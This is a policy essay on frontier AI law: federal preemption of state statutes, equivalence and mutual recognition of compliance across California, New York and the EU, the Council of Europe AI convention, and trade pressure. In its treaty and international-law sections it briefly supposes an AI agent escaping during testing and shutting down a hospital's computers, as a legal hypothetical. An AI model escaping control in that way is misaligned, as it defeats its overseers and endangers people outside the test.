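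Industry relies more on arguments about cost. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, and counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate is also weak evidence about frontier laws, because most of the 131 laws concern other things. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, worries that conflicting rules will hurt smaller businesses, but a company with the money for a training run of 10²⁶ operations can also afford to review three similar statutes.

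Opponents of preemption don't trust Congress to keep a federal law up to date. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. That same month, 203 lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a panel on 1 December. That objection applies more strongly to a preemption clause with no end date.

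*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia would concede catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep fraud, deepfakes and children's safety for the states. His own bill dealt with frontier developers, but he says states stepped in because Congress had not acted. The disagreement over frontier AI is therefore partly about timing. Preemption is easier to justify once a federal law is working than on the day it passes, when the Under Secretary has written no rules and licensed no verifiers. Congress could keep each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect.

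### Who decides which law is more protective?

According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan's outline of 19 November 2026 replaces the Section 9 clause with "floor preemption", which lets states set stricter rules than the federal law but not weaker ones. Democrats will control both chambers from January, as Lau and colleagues report, but President Trump could still veto her revised bill. None of the speakers on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

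A federal floor, which displaces only weaker state laws, gives industry very little. Developers have to obey the federal law anyway, so removing a weaker state law saves them only some duplicate paperwork, and the strictest state can still add duties. For California, New York and Illinois, however, a floor is very different from Section 9, provided someone can determine which of their duties are more protective than the federal ones.

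It is often unclear which of two laws is stronger. California gives developers longer than the July bill to report most incidents, but only California protects employees who report dangers. A court comparing the two laws as a whole would have to decide whether faster reporting matters more than protecting whistleblowers. If it compared them duty by duty, California would keep its employee protections and lose its reporting deadline. Even versions of a single duty can be hard to rank. For example, a state that made developers publish more about their security would inform the public better, but might also help thieves.

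The reported outline does not settle who would decide whether a state law is more protective. The financial privacy law of 1999 leaves more protective state laws in force and lets a federal agency determine which ones qualify. Federal medical privacy rules define "more stringent" in detail, and courts apply the definition when a dispute arises. An agency would be quicker than the courts and know more about AI. But the Under Secretary would work for a president, and an administration like the present one could rule that almost no state law was more protective.

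Courts are slower, but they are a better choice while the White House is suing states over their AI laws. A clause could give them a test they can apply:

> A State requirement is more protective if it covers more models or developers, requires an earlier or fuller report, or sets a stricter safety standard than the corresponding requirement of this Act. A court shall compare the laws requirement by requirement. A State requirement remains in force until a court finds otherwise, unless a developer cannot comply with both.

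A developer could still argue that a fuller public report makes theft easier. Congress could address that concern by letting the developer send security details to the state confidentially.

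## Can compliance with one country's law count in another?

A court that compares a state safety law with a federal one at least works within a single country. A developer that sells in the EU, California and New York has three regulators, and none of them has to accept a report that the developer sent to another. Drafters have four ways to reduce the duplication:

| Technique | What the government accepts | Example |
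|---|---|---|
| Reference to international standards | A shared text as a starting point | WTO rules on product requirements |
| Presumption of conformity | Compliance with a listed standard, as provisional proof of compliance with the law | EU harmonised standards |
| Equivalence | Compliance with another law instead of its own | SB 53's clause on federal incident reporting |
| Mutual recognition | Another country's tests, audits or inspections | EU-US agreement on medicine factories |

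### Starting from an international standard

Under Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement, a government must base a technical regulation on any relevant international standard, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's aim. If the regulation follows the standard and pursues an aim such as safety, a WTO panel must presume that it doesn't restrict trade unnecessarily, although a complaining country can try to prove otherwise.

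The standard must come from a body that has recognised activities in standardisation and is open to all WTO members, as the Appellate Body held in *US–Tuna II* (2012). The EU's Code of Practice fails that test, and so would a set of safety practices that the largest AI companies agreed among themselves. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) should pass easily. Their joint AI subcommittee had published 31 standards by August 2024 and was working on 36 more, according to Azevedo.

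The best known of these, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), requires an organisation to adopt a policy for managing AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. An outside body can then certify the organisation. The standard applies to a bank with a chatbot as well as to a frontier developer, so it leaves out most of what frontier laws cover. It doesn't specify how much help with a biological weapon is too much, how to test whether a model could escape control, or which attackers the security around model weights should stop. A developer with reckless thresholds could probably still get a certificate if it followed the required management process. A government that wanted stricter frontier rules could therefore argue that 42001 was an inappropriate basis for them.

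The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act uses looser wording, requiring a large developer to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches" into its framework. California imposes a similar duty. Neither requires the developer to follow any particular standard, and following one doesn't prove compliance with the rest of the law.

The loose wording makes documents easier to reuse. The Code of Practice isn't an international standard in trade law, but a developer could reasonably call it a widely accepted approach and describe its EU measures in its American framework. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could also make the duty stricter without new legislation, because the bill's minimum requirements for frameworks must cover this item too. The Under Secretary could name a standard and require developers to explain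 any departure from it.

### The EU's presumption of conformity

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider of any nationality that follows it is presumed under Article 40 of the AI Act to comply with the duties the standard covers.

The Code of Practice has a weaker effect than a harmonised standard. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until one is available, but following it does not create a presumption of compliance under the Act. If a developer protects its weights exactly as the Code describes and thieves still steal them, the developer has good evidence that its security was adequate, but the Commission may disagree. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard, the Commission would first have to overcome the presumption.

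No harmonised standard for frontier models appears to exist yet. The Commission's first request, in 2023, concerned high-risk systems, and the standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. They also chose to write a new quality-management standard for those systems instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001. The Code may therefore remain the main way to show compliance for years. This has an advantage because methods for testing frontier models change within months, and a presumption of conformity based on an old test would protect developers who had stopped looking for new dangers.

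### When a federal report satisfies a state

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains a true equivalence clause. It works in four steps:

1. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its incident-reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
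2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal document instead.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting rules as far as it meets the federal ones. If it breaks the federal ones, it also violates SB 53.
4. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal document no longer qualifies.

Because guidance can qualify, a developer can make a voluntary federal standard binding on itself by choosing it. The developer can later revoke that choice and return to California's rules.

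New York copied California's idea of letting developers comply through federal rules, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls "federal reciprocity". Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that a new office within the Department of Financial Services decides which federal rules qualify. The main difference is that New York requires a developer that takes the federal route to send the state copies of its federal incident reports, under the wording in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California's clause has no such requirement, so California could learn of an incident late or not at all. New York's version is better because sending a copy takes almost no effort.

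It is less clear whether Illinois's SB 315 has an equivalence clause, and a developer shouldn't assume that a federal report would satisfy it.

The California and New York clauses have had little effect, because Congress hasn't passed a frontier reporting law. They cover only incident reports, not safety frameworks or release reports. They also apply only to federal standards, so California can't designate New York's law or the EU's, even if either is stricter.

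If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and left the state laws in place, California would probably find the Act's reporting rules strict enough, because they set a shorter deadline and cover more thefts of weights. However, if a frontier model gave a terrorist help that was also available from a free model, the resulting attack might be reportable in California but not federally. SB 53 doesn't specify how the office should compare the two laws. A state could avoid the question by accepting the federal report only for incidents that the federal law covers.

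### Accepting foreign tests and audits

Most of the EU's mutual recognition agreements let each side's laboratories certify products against the other's rules, but neither side accepts the other's rules in place of its own. For example, an American laboratory can test radio equipment against EU rules, and the EU accepts its certificate.

Article 39 of the AI Act extends this approach to AI. If a foreign body's home country has an agreement with the EU, the body can do the work of a notified body, an organisation that certifies products under EU law. It must meet the same requirements as a European one or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. This could help the maker of an AI medical device but not a frontier developer, because notified bodies certify only high-risk systems and have no role under the chapter on general-purpose models.

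The EU-US agreement on medicine factories goes further, and could be a model for frontier audits. Each side relies on the other's inspectors, so a factory in Ireland doesn't normally need a second routine inspection by Americans. The two sides first agreed on this in 1998, but it began to work only after they rewrote the deal in 2017. The American regulator then assessed each member state's inspectorate, finishing in July 2019. Drug manufacturing was already a mature field with detailed rules, whereas frontier auditing has very few experienced inspectors and no settled method.

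The FRONTIER Act's annual compliance audit doesn't assess whether a developer has adequately reduced systemic risk, so it wouldn't give the EU proof that the developer had done so. A licensed verifier's report would be more useful because it does cover adequacy. The American bill has no clause accepting foreign audits either, but it doesn't require the annual auditor to be American. One firm could therefore conduct a developer's annual audit under the bill and act as its outside evaluator under the EU's Code.

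Trade law encourages recognition but limits favouritism. Under the TBT Agreement, governments should accept foreign test results whenever possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. Article VII of GATS requires a government that recognises one country's certificates for service suppliers to give other countries an adequate opportunity to negotiate a similar deal or show that their own certificates deserve recognition. So if the EU recognised American auditors first, it couldn't then refuse to consider Korean ones.

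Governments can share tests without formal recognition. In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Each government could use the results as evidence and still run its own tests.

### One framework and one theft

Suppose an American developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a closed model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It sells access in the EU, California and New York, and has signed the Code of Practice. The New York law is in force.

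| Document | Can the developer reuse it? |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | Mostly. The EU version needs extra material, such as harmful manipulation and the reasons for the developer's risk limits |
| Report on a new model | Partly. The detailed EU report goes to the AI Office, and the developer can draw the American reports from it |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Yes, between California and New York |
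| Outside test results | Yes, as evidence in all three places |
| Incident report | The facts, but not the filing |

SB 53 lets a developer publish its transparency report as part of a system card, the longer document that many companies already release with a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises developers to check whether their existing frameworks meet New York's new requirements.

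Using one framework in every jurisdiction still carries legal risk. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it publishes one framework containing everything it promised the EU's AI Office, California can enforce many of those promises too. Its lawyers may therefore prefer a short framework for the US and a longer, confidential one for the AI Office, which would leave the public able to see less.

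The internal-use summaries are due every three months in both states. California lets the developer set another reasonable schedule by writing to the state, but New York must agree to the new schedule, according to Cooley. The developer should therefore settle the schedule with New York first, then give California the same dates.

The incident is a harder case. On day 0, the developer discovers that outsiders have copied the model's weights. On day 20, it learns that they used the model to shut down a hospital's computers and that a patient died as a result.

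| Event | EU, under the Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, day 0 | Report by day 5 | No report | Probably no report |
| Death, day 20 | Report by day 22 or day 30 | Report by day 35 | Report by day 23 |

The EU deadline after the attack is two days if the shutdown counts as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or ten days if the developer reports only the death. The New York column assumes that the state's definition of an incident follows California's, as most of its law now does.

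Sources differ on when New York's 72 hours begin. Under the governor's memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), they begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that a reasonable belief that one has occurred is enough. A cautious developer would count from the reasonable belief, since an investigation into whether a stolen model played any part could take weeks.

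The 24-hour deadline for imminent risks in California's SB 53 also applies only once a theft has hurt somebody. If the thieves announced on day 1 that they would attack a hospital the next morning, the law wouldn't require the developer to warn anyone. A shared reporting form wouldn't fix this, because the states and the EU disagree about what counts as an incident.

If a federal law were designated, the developer could file one federal report and send a copy to New York. It would still have to file separately with the AI Office.

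### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a far more ambitious system. States would create an International AI Organization to certify countries, rather than companies or models, after checking that they had put minimum safety standards into law and could enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting advanced chips to those countries.

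They suggest one possible set of standards, under which countries would license frontier models trained using more than a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations (a tenth of the EU's figure), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies on its behalf.

In the strongest version, a country could get its certificate only if its own law contained the trade restrictions. Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an agreement because each hopes another will take on the burden. Under this version, punishment would be automatic unless governments acted together to prevent it.

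The proposal is modeled on aviation. A United Nations agency sets safety standards for flying, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if its regulator doesn't meet them. Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This is good evidence that the threat of exclusion changes laws, but weaker evidence that it reduces money laundering. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure.

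The proposal would require certified countries to ban imports of any product developed with AI from an uncertified country. Customs officers would find this ban very hard to apply, because they can't tell from a finished car which chatbot its engineers used, and anyone can download open weights without passing through customs.

Politics is another obstacle. Trager and colleagues accept that powerful states have diverging interests and might use inspections to learn each other's secrets. They would therefore have each leading company's home government inspect it, which protects the secrets but makes the certificate depend on that government's honesty. They also warn that if a few large markets left, the strongest version of the agreement could weaken or the agreement could end.

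The paper's appendix on trade law argues that the restrictions could rely on the WTO's exceptions for health and security, and would probably pass the necessity test if they were effective. It leaves out the closest precedent. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In *US–Shrimp* (1998), the Appellate Body accepted the aim but ruled against the way the ban was applied. The United States had in effect required other countries to adopt its own programme, and had refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats had used the approved equipment. It then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes, and won a follow-up case in 2001.

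An AI ban could easily repeat the first mistake, because a careful laboratory in an uncertified country would lose its export markets if its government had passed no law. The ban would be much easier to defend if such a laboratory could qualify through direct inspection, and the organisation would already have inspectors for small countries.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of states might have to start the system. This would be quicker, but the group's rules would count as international standards under the TBT Agreement only if every WTO member could join, so a group limited to allies would lose that advantage.

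### Would the weakest law set the level?

Recognizing compliance with another country's law mainly saves specialists' time. Few people can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. If three governments each require the same test, those people have less time to look for dangers that nobody has tested for. During an incident, the engineers who should be containing the damage may have to help write several reports.

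But a developer will choose the easiest route a government accepts. Suppose Country A requires independent tests but accepts Country B's certificates, and Country B lets developers test themselves. Developers can then avoid Country A's independent tests by getting certified in Country B. The same can happen if Country B also requires independent tests but accepts certificates from Country C, which does not.

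New York shows how adopting another state's wording can reduce protection, even without formal recognition of compliance with that state's law. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* criticised California's law as hard to update and called New York's RAISE Act, which still included a release ban, a better model. The following month, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on condition that the legislature rewrite it largely in California's language. The final law dropped the ban and, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, also lacks third-party audits and whistleblower protections. Developers gained similar laws in the two states, partly because New York gave up its stricter duties.

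But legislative leaders did keep the 72-hour deadline, which Hochul had wanted to extend to 15 days. A legislature can therefore copy most of another law and still insist on the duties it cares about. The same approach would work between countries:

> A developer may submit a document prepared for another country's law if the document covers everything this Act requires or the developer adds what is missing. The regulator may rely on a foreign test only if it has reviewed the tester's methods and can obtain the full results. A report to a foreign authority does not replace an incident report under this Act.

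The clause accepts documents and tests, not foreign law as a whole, so a weak foreign law can't lower the domestic standard. A certificate that Country B had merely accepted from Country C would not count unless the regulator had reviewed the original tester. Developers would still have to report incidents more than once, but regulators could agree on a common form so that sending a second copy takes only a few minutes.

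## Do AI treaties and trade deals decide what legislators write?

When a legislature copies or recognises another country's safety law, it usually does so by choice. No AI treaty in force obliges a country to pass a frontier AI law, and the statements governments have signed about AI mostly don't require them to act. The United States has put more pressure on other countries' digital rules through tariffs and trade deals than these agreements have, but it is hard to show that this pressure changed a frontier AI law.

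### The first AI treaty

In October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the EU isn't one. If four more signatories ratified in January 2027, including three member states, the convention would enter into force on 1 May.

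South Korea and China took no part in the negotiations. They could join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and every existing party would have to agree.

Article 1 of the Council of Europe's AI convention requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". The word "maintain" lets a government rely on laws it already has, and "other" lets it avoid legislation. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) mentions guidance, industry agreements and measures that are not legally binding. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but a government accused of doing too little would cite it.

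Article 16 is the convention's closest provision to a frontier safety duty. It requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must require testing before first use, but only "where appropriate". The article covers the worst risks, since a model that helped terrorists kill thousands of people would threaten the right to life. But the convention has no compute threshold, no duty to protect model weights and no deadline for reporting incidents.

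The convention is looser still for private companies, which train nearly all frontier models. A party must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, the party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it chooses. Voluntary measures can be enough, according to the explanatory report. Britain could therefore ratify and argue that its AI Security Institute's voluntary tests meet the duty.

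A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, regretted that the draft treaty did not cover public and private actors equally. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links this difference to the setting in which governments negotiated the treaty. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

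The EU's declaration promises to apply the treaty through the AI Act, which the EU had already passed. The explanatory report lists the Act among the texts that the negotiators took into account, so in this case the influence ran mostly from the law to the treaty.

### What the convention leaves out

The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. The explanatory report keeps "dual use" systems within scope as far as they are intended for other purposes. A model that a company sells to banks would stay covered even if an intelligence service also used it, but the service's own use could be exempt.

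The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing has "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Testing an agent with hacking skills and a possible route to the internet could have that potential, so the convention could apply before the agent escaped. This makes the convention's wording better suited to escaped AI agents than the AI Act's exclusion for testing, which depends mainly on whether the model has reached the market.

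This may not help the Commission much. The EU's declaration refers to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems, and does not mention developing or testing them. EU legislators could still borrow the convention's idea for an amendment to the AI Act:

> The exclusion for research and testing does not apply if the test could foreseeably cause serious harm to people or systems outside it.

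Enforcement is mostly diplomatic. Within two years of joining, parties must report on what they have done, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they agree on. No court or panel has automatic authority to rule on a breach, and a party can leave with about three months' notice.

Federal countries can also limit their obligations. If the United States ratified and used the federal clause, the federal government would have to recommend the relevant provisions to states such as California but would not have to make them legislate. Article 22 lets every party protect people more than the convention requires, so developers cannot use the treaty to argue against a stricter law.

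### A duty to prevent harm abroad

Some states may already have a duty to control dangerous AI under customary international law. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged farmland in Washington State. The tribunal held in 1941 that a state may not let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters. The court said that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.

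Applied to AI, the argument is that the United States must take reasonable care to prevent serious harm because it knows its companies are building models that could help attackers abroad and it has authority over those companies. Lawyers call this duty "due diligence". A state may breach it by doing nothing about a serious risk it knows about, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm occurs.

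The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out a detailed version in 2001. Its articles on hazardous activities cover those with a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. Many people describe frontier AI as the second kind. Under the articles, states should require prior authorisation for such activities, assess the risks and warn other countries that might be affected. A licensing law for frontier models would fit this scheme well.

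But the articles are not a treaty, and they concern harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", such as toxic fumes drifting across a border. Publishing a model's weights has no physical consequence in the ordinary sense, and a model usually harms people abroad only after someone there chooses to misuse it. An agent that escapes and shuts down a foreign hospital's computers fits the articles better, because no human attacker comes between the developer and the harm.

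Governments also disagree about whether the duty applies online. In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed that states "should not knowingly allow" others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, but presented this as a voluntary norm. Britain argued in 2021 that states had not yet established a specific due-diligence rule for cyberspace. Other governments, including France's, think one exists.

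Even if the duty applies, it doesn't require a statute. The United States could argue that its voluntary testing programme and criminal law amount to reasonable care. Another government would also struggle to bring a case against the United States or China, because the International Court of Justice needs both states' consent and neither country accepts its jurisdiction in general.

European human rights law comes closer to imposing a duty to legislate. *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) concerned an explosion at a rubbish tip that killed 39 people living nearby. The European Court of Human Rights held that states must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of activities that threaten life. The ruling matters for Britain and the other members of the Council of Europe, but not for the United States. Nobody knows how the court would apply it to a frontier model, especially one trained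 abroad. The ruling also leaves governments considerable freedom in how they protect people.

These arguments are too uncertain to force a parliament to act, but they do support one inexpensive addition to a frontier law. Incident reports go to the regulator at home, while the likely victims may live somewhere else. A law could say:

> If an incident report shows a serious risk to people in another country, the regulator shall promptly warn that country's government. It may withhold details that would help an attacker.

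### Promises without legal force

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. These company commitments did not require any government to legislate. The G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, from October 2023, likewise lists voluntary actions for developers.

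These texts still influenced legislation by establishing a practice that legislators could make compulsory. According to the findings in California's SB 53, major developers already publish frontier frameworks voluntarily, but not all report enough. The law then required large developers to publish them. The other half of the Seoul promise was not to release a model when the risk is too high, and SB 53 does not itself require that.

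Diplomacy between the United States and China is at an earlier stage. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A dialogue requires the two governments to talk at most, so neither has to change its law. The incident channel could become useful if domestic laws let regulators pass on what developers report.

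The EU wants something more formal. In November, Brussels hoped that President Trump's rebuke by voters in the American midterm elections had made a deal more attainable, according to the Financial Times' *EU renews push for global AI rules after midterms weaken Trump* (2026). On 1 December, several EU ministers called for closer international cooperation, and Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, wanted the EU to initiate an agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report. Hungary had already proposed placing independent evaluators in frontier laboratories, a measure that Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* describes as mandatory.

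France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the idea that AI safety is a matter only for other parts of the world, Newsbomb reports. EU leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

If negotiators want a pact to change national law, they will have to write more precisely than the Council of Europe did. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each party to prohibit banned activities by people on its territory and to enact criminal penalties. A frontier pact could use similar wording:

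> Each Party shall enact legislation that requires any developer training a frontier model in its territory to test the model before release, protect its weights and report serious incidents to a public authority.

The negotiators would also need to agree on a definition of a frontier model, or each country could choose a threshold that excluded its own companies. A government could still break this promise, but it could not plausibly claim that a voluntary code fulfilled it.

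### AI clauses in trade agreements

Some recent trade agreements mention AI. The best known is the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020 and South Korea joined in 2024. Its parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for trusted, safe and responsible AI. They must also endeavour to consider internationally recognised principles, such as transparency and fairness, when adopting the frameworks.

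"Shall" makes this a legal duty, but "endeavour" means the duty is only to try. A government could probably comply by either publishing guidance for companies or passing a strict licensing law. South Korea passed its AI Basic Act seven months after it joined, but its parliament had been working on AI bills for years, so the timing is weak evidence that the agreement caused the law.

Other chapters of trade agreements restrict regulators much more. A source-code clause can prevent a regulator from demanding a developer's source code, and a rule against discrimination can make a local-audit requirement unlawful. A drafter who searches an agreement only for "artificial intelligence" will miss these rules.

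### Tariffs and joint statements

In August 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export limits against countries whose digital taxes, digital services laws or digital markets rules he considered discriminatory. He did not name frontier safety laws. In December, the US Trade Representative warned that the United States might impose fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU kept treating American ones unfairly. The companies it listed included Mistral, France's main frontier developer.

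Such threats don't require a breach of a trade agreement. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the government retaliate against foreign measures it finds "unreasonable or discriminatory" if they burden American commerce. Section 301 has become more important since February 2026, when the Supreme Court held that the emergency-powers law behind many of the 2025 tariffs did not authorise them. A frontier AI law could therefore comply with WTO rules and still lead to a tariff, although that tariff might break WTO rules.

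The deals that followed the first tariffs contain several promises about digital rules:

| Text | What it says about digital rules | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| US-UK general terms, May 2025 | The two sides will negotiate provisions on digital trade | Not legally binding, according to its own text |
| EU-US joint statement, August 2025 | Both sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers" | Political |
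| US-Malaysia agreement, October 2025 | Malaysia must not discriminate against American digital services | Treaty, binding once in force |
| US-South Korea joint fact sheet, November 2025 | American companies "do not face unnecessary barriers" from digital laws, including platform rules | Political |

The EU and South Korea did not promise to change their AI laws. The Korean text mentions network fees and online platforms, and the EU text rules out network fees. But the words "unjustified" and "unnecessary" are vague enough that American officials could later cite them against an audit requirement or a safety test.

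The Malaysian promise is stronger because it is written as a treaty obligation. Malaysia could still test every frontier model above a neutral threshold, but it probably could not single out American models for testing.

### Did pressure weaken the EU's frontier rules?

In November 2025, three months after the joint statement, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The timing might suggest, but does not prove, that the final law of July 2026 was a concession to Washington.

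The Omnibus did weaken or delay several rules. It moved the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component and softened the duty to train staff in AI, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments. But it added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

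Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the amendments to the EU AI Act did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The unofficial guide lists 11 changes, none of them to the main duties in Articles 53 and 55. Enforcement may even have become stricter for frontier developers. The guide describes new powers for the AI Office to demand information, conduct evaluations, order corrections and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

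The guide presents these as powers over providers of general-purpose models, but they probably concern the AI systems that those providers build on their own models. The new articles come after the existing article on such systems, and Article 101 separately covers fines for the models themselves. If so, a developer could face daily penalties over its chatbot but only an ordinary fine over the model inside it.

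According to Recital 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators made the amendments because delays to the technical standards for high-risk systems, the national authorities and the arrangements for certifying products had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is not conclusive, because legislators would be unlikely to admit in a recital that they had given in to a foreign government. But the standards really were late, and companies would have had to meet detailed duties without them.

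In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, also asked for a delay. They wanted a two-year pause covering both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The EU delayed the high-risk duties, which affect European manufacturers, banks and employers, but kept the model duties, which fall mostly on American companies. A concession designed to please Washington would probably have delayed the model duties instead.

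The United States had also tried to influence the frontier rules more directly. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice. The Commission still published the Code in July, and the model duties began to apply on schedule in August. American objections may have softened particular passages, but companies and European governments were lobbying at the same time, and researchers can't separate these influences from the drafts alone. Internal correspondence might show what effect the American objections had, as it did for the trade department's requests about source code.

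Britain is a more plausible case of a frontier law held back by foreign pressure. In 2024 the government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Guardian, citing unnamed Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. Ministers also had domestic reasons to wait, including the hope of attracting investment and a dispute over AI and copyright. The sources may be right about the motive, but without a published draft nobody can tell which duties Britain would otherwise have imposed.
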